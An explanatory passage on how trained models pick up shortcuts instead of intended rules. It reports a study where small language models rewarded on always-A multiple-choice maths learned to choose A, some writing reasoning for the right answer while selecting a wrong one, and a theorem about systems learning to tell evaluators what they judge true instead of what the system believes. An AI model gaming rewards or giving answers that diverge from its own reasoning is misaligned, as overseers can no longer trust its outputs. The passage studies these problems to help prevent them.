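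Language models allow a more direct test, because many already have the intended skill. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) rewarded models for correct answers to multiple-choice maths problems in which the correct option was always A, then tested them with the options in random order. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, close to the 25% expected by chance, and it chose A 94% of the time. The larger Qwen2.5 models stayed accurate, including one slightly smaller than this Llama model, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

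Some of the affected models could still do the maths. In 66% of the test problems, Qwen2.5-3B wrote reasoning that supported the correct answer and then selected a wrong option, according to a language model that judged the outputs. The model had learned the intended rule in pretraining, but the ambiguous reward still moved it to the shortcut. Another 200 training steps with the options shuffled helped some runs more than others, and two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A for about 84% of questions on other subjects. All of these models are small by current standards, and stronger ones may be less susceptible to the shortcut.

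There is also a theoretical argument that training feedback alone can't guarantee that a model learns the intended rule. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI system that should report what it believes but could instead learn to give the answers that human evaluators would judge to be true. The two policies earn the same feedback whenever the evaluators are right, so no feedback strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce the honest system, even if every evaluation during training is correct. Pretraining could still make the honest policy very likely, so the theorem doesn't show how often models learn the intended rule in practice.

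A stronger argument is that the data may not determine which rule is intended. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered them a yellow gem and a red line. The agents went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. That was a mistake only if the designers cared about shape rather than colour, and nothing in the training mazes indicates which they cared about. Similarly, whether the red bonnet counts as a shortcut depends on the model's purpose. Two models with different purposes could start from the same encoder and train on the same photos, so the difference in purpose has to come from the developers.

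Developers may not need to add much. ACE needed one human choice, and DivDis needed 16 labels in the Waterbirds test, but both methods also needed data in which the rules give different answers. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) similarly assumes that developers can train agents in situations where the intended goal and its substitute require different actions, and that the reward is reliable there. For the remote district, such data could be a few dozen photos with known locations, taken by several visitors. Developers could first test the model on these photos, and add them to the training data only if the model depends on the bonnet.
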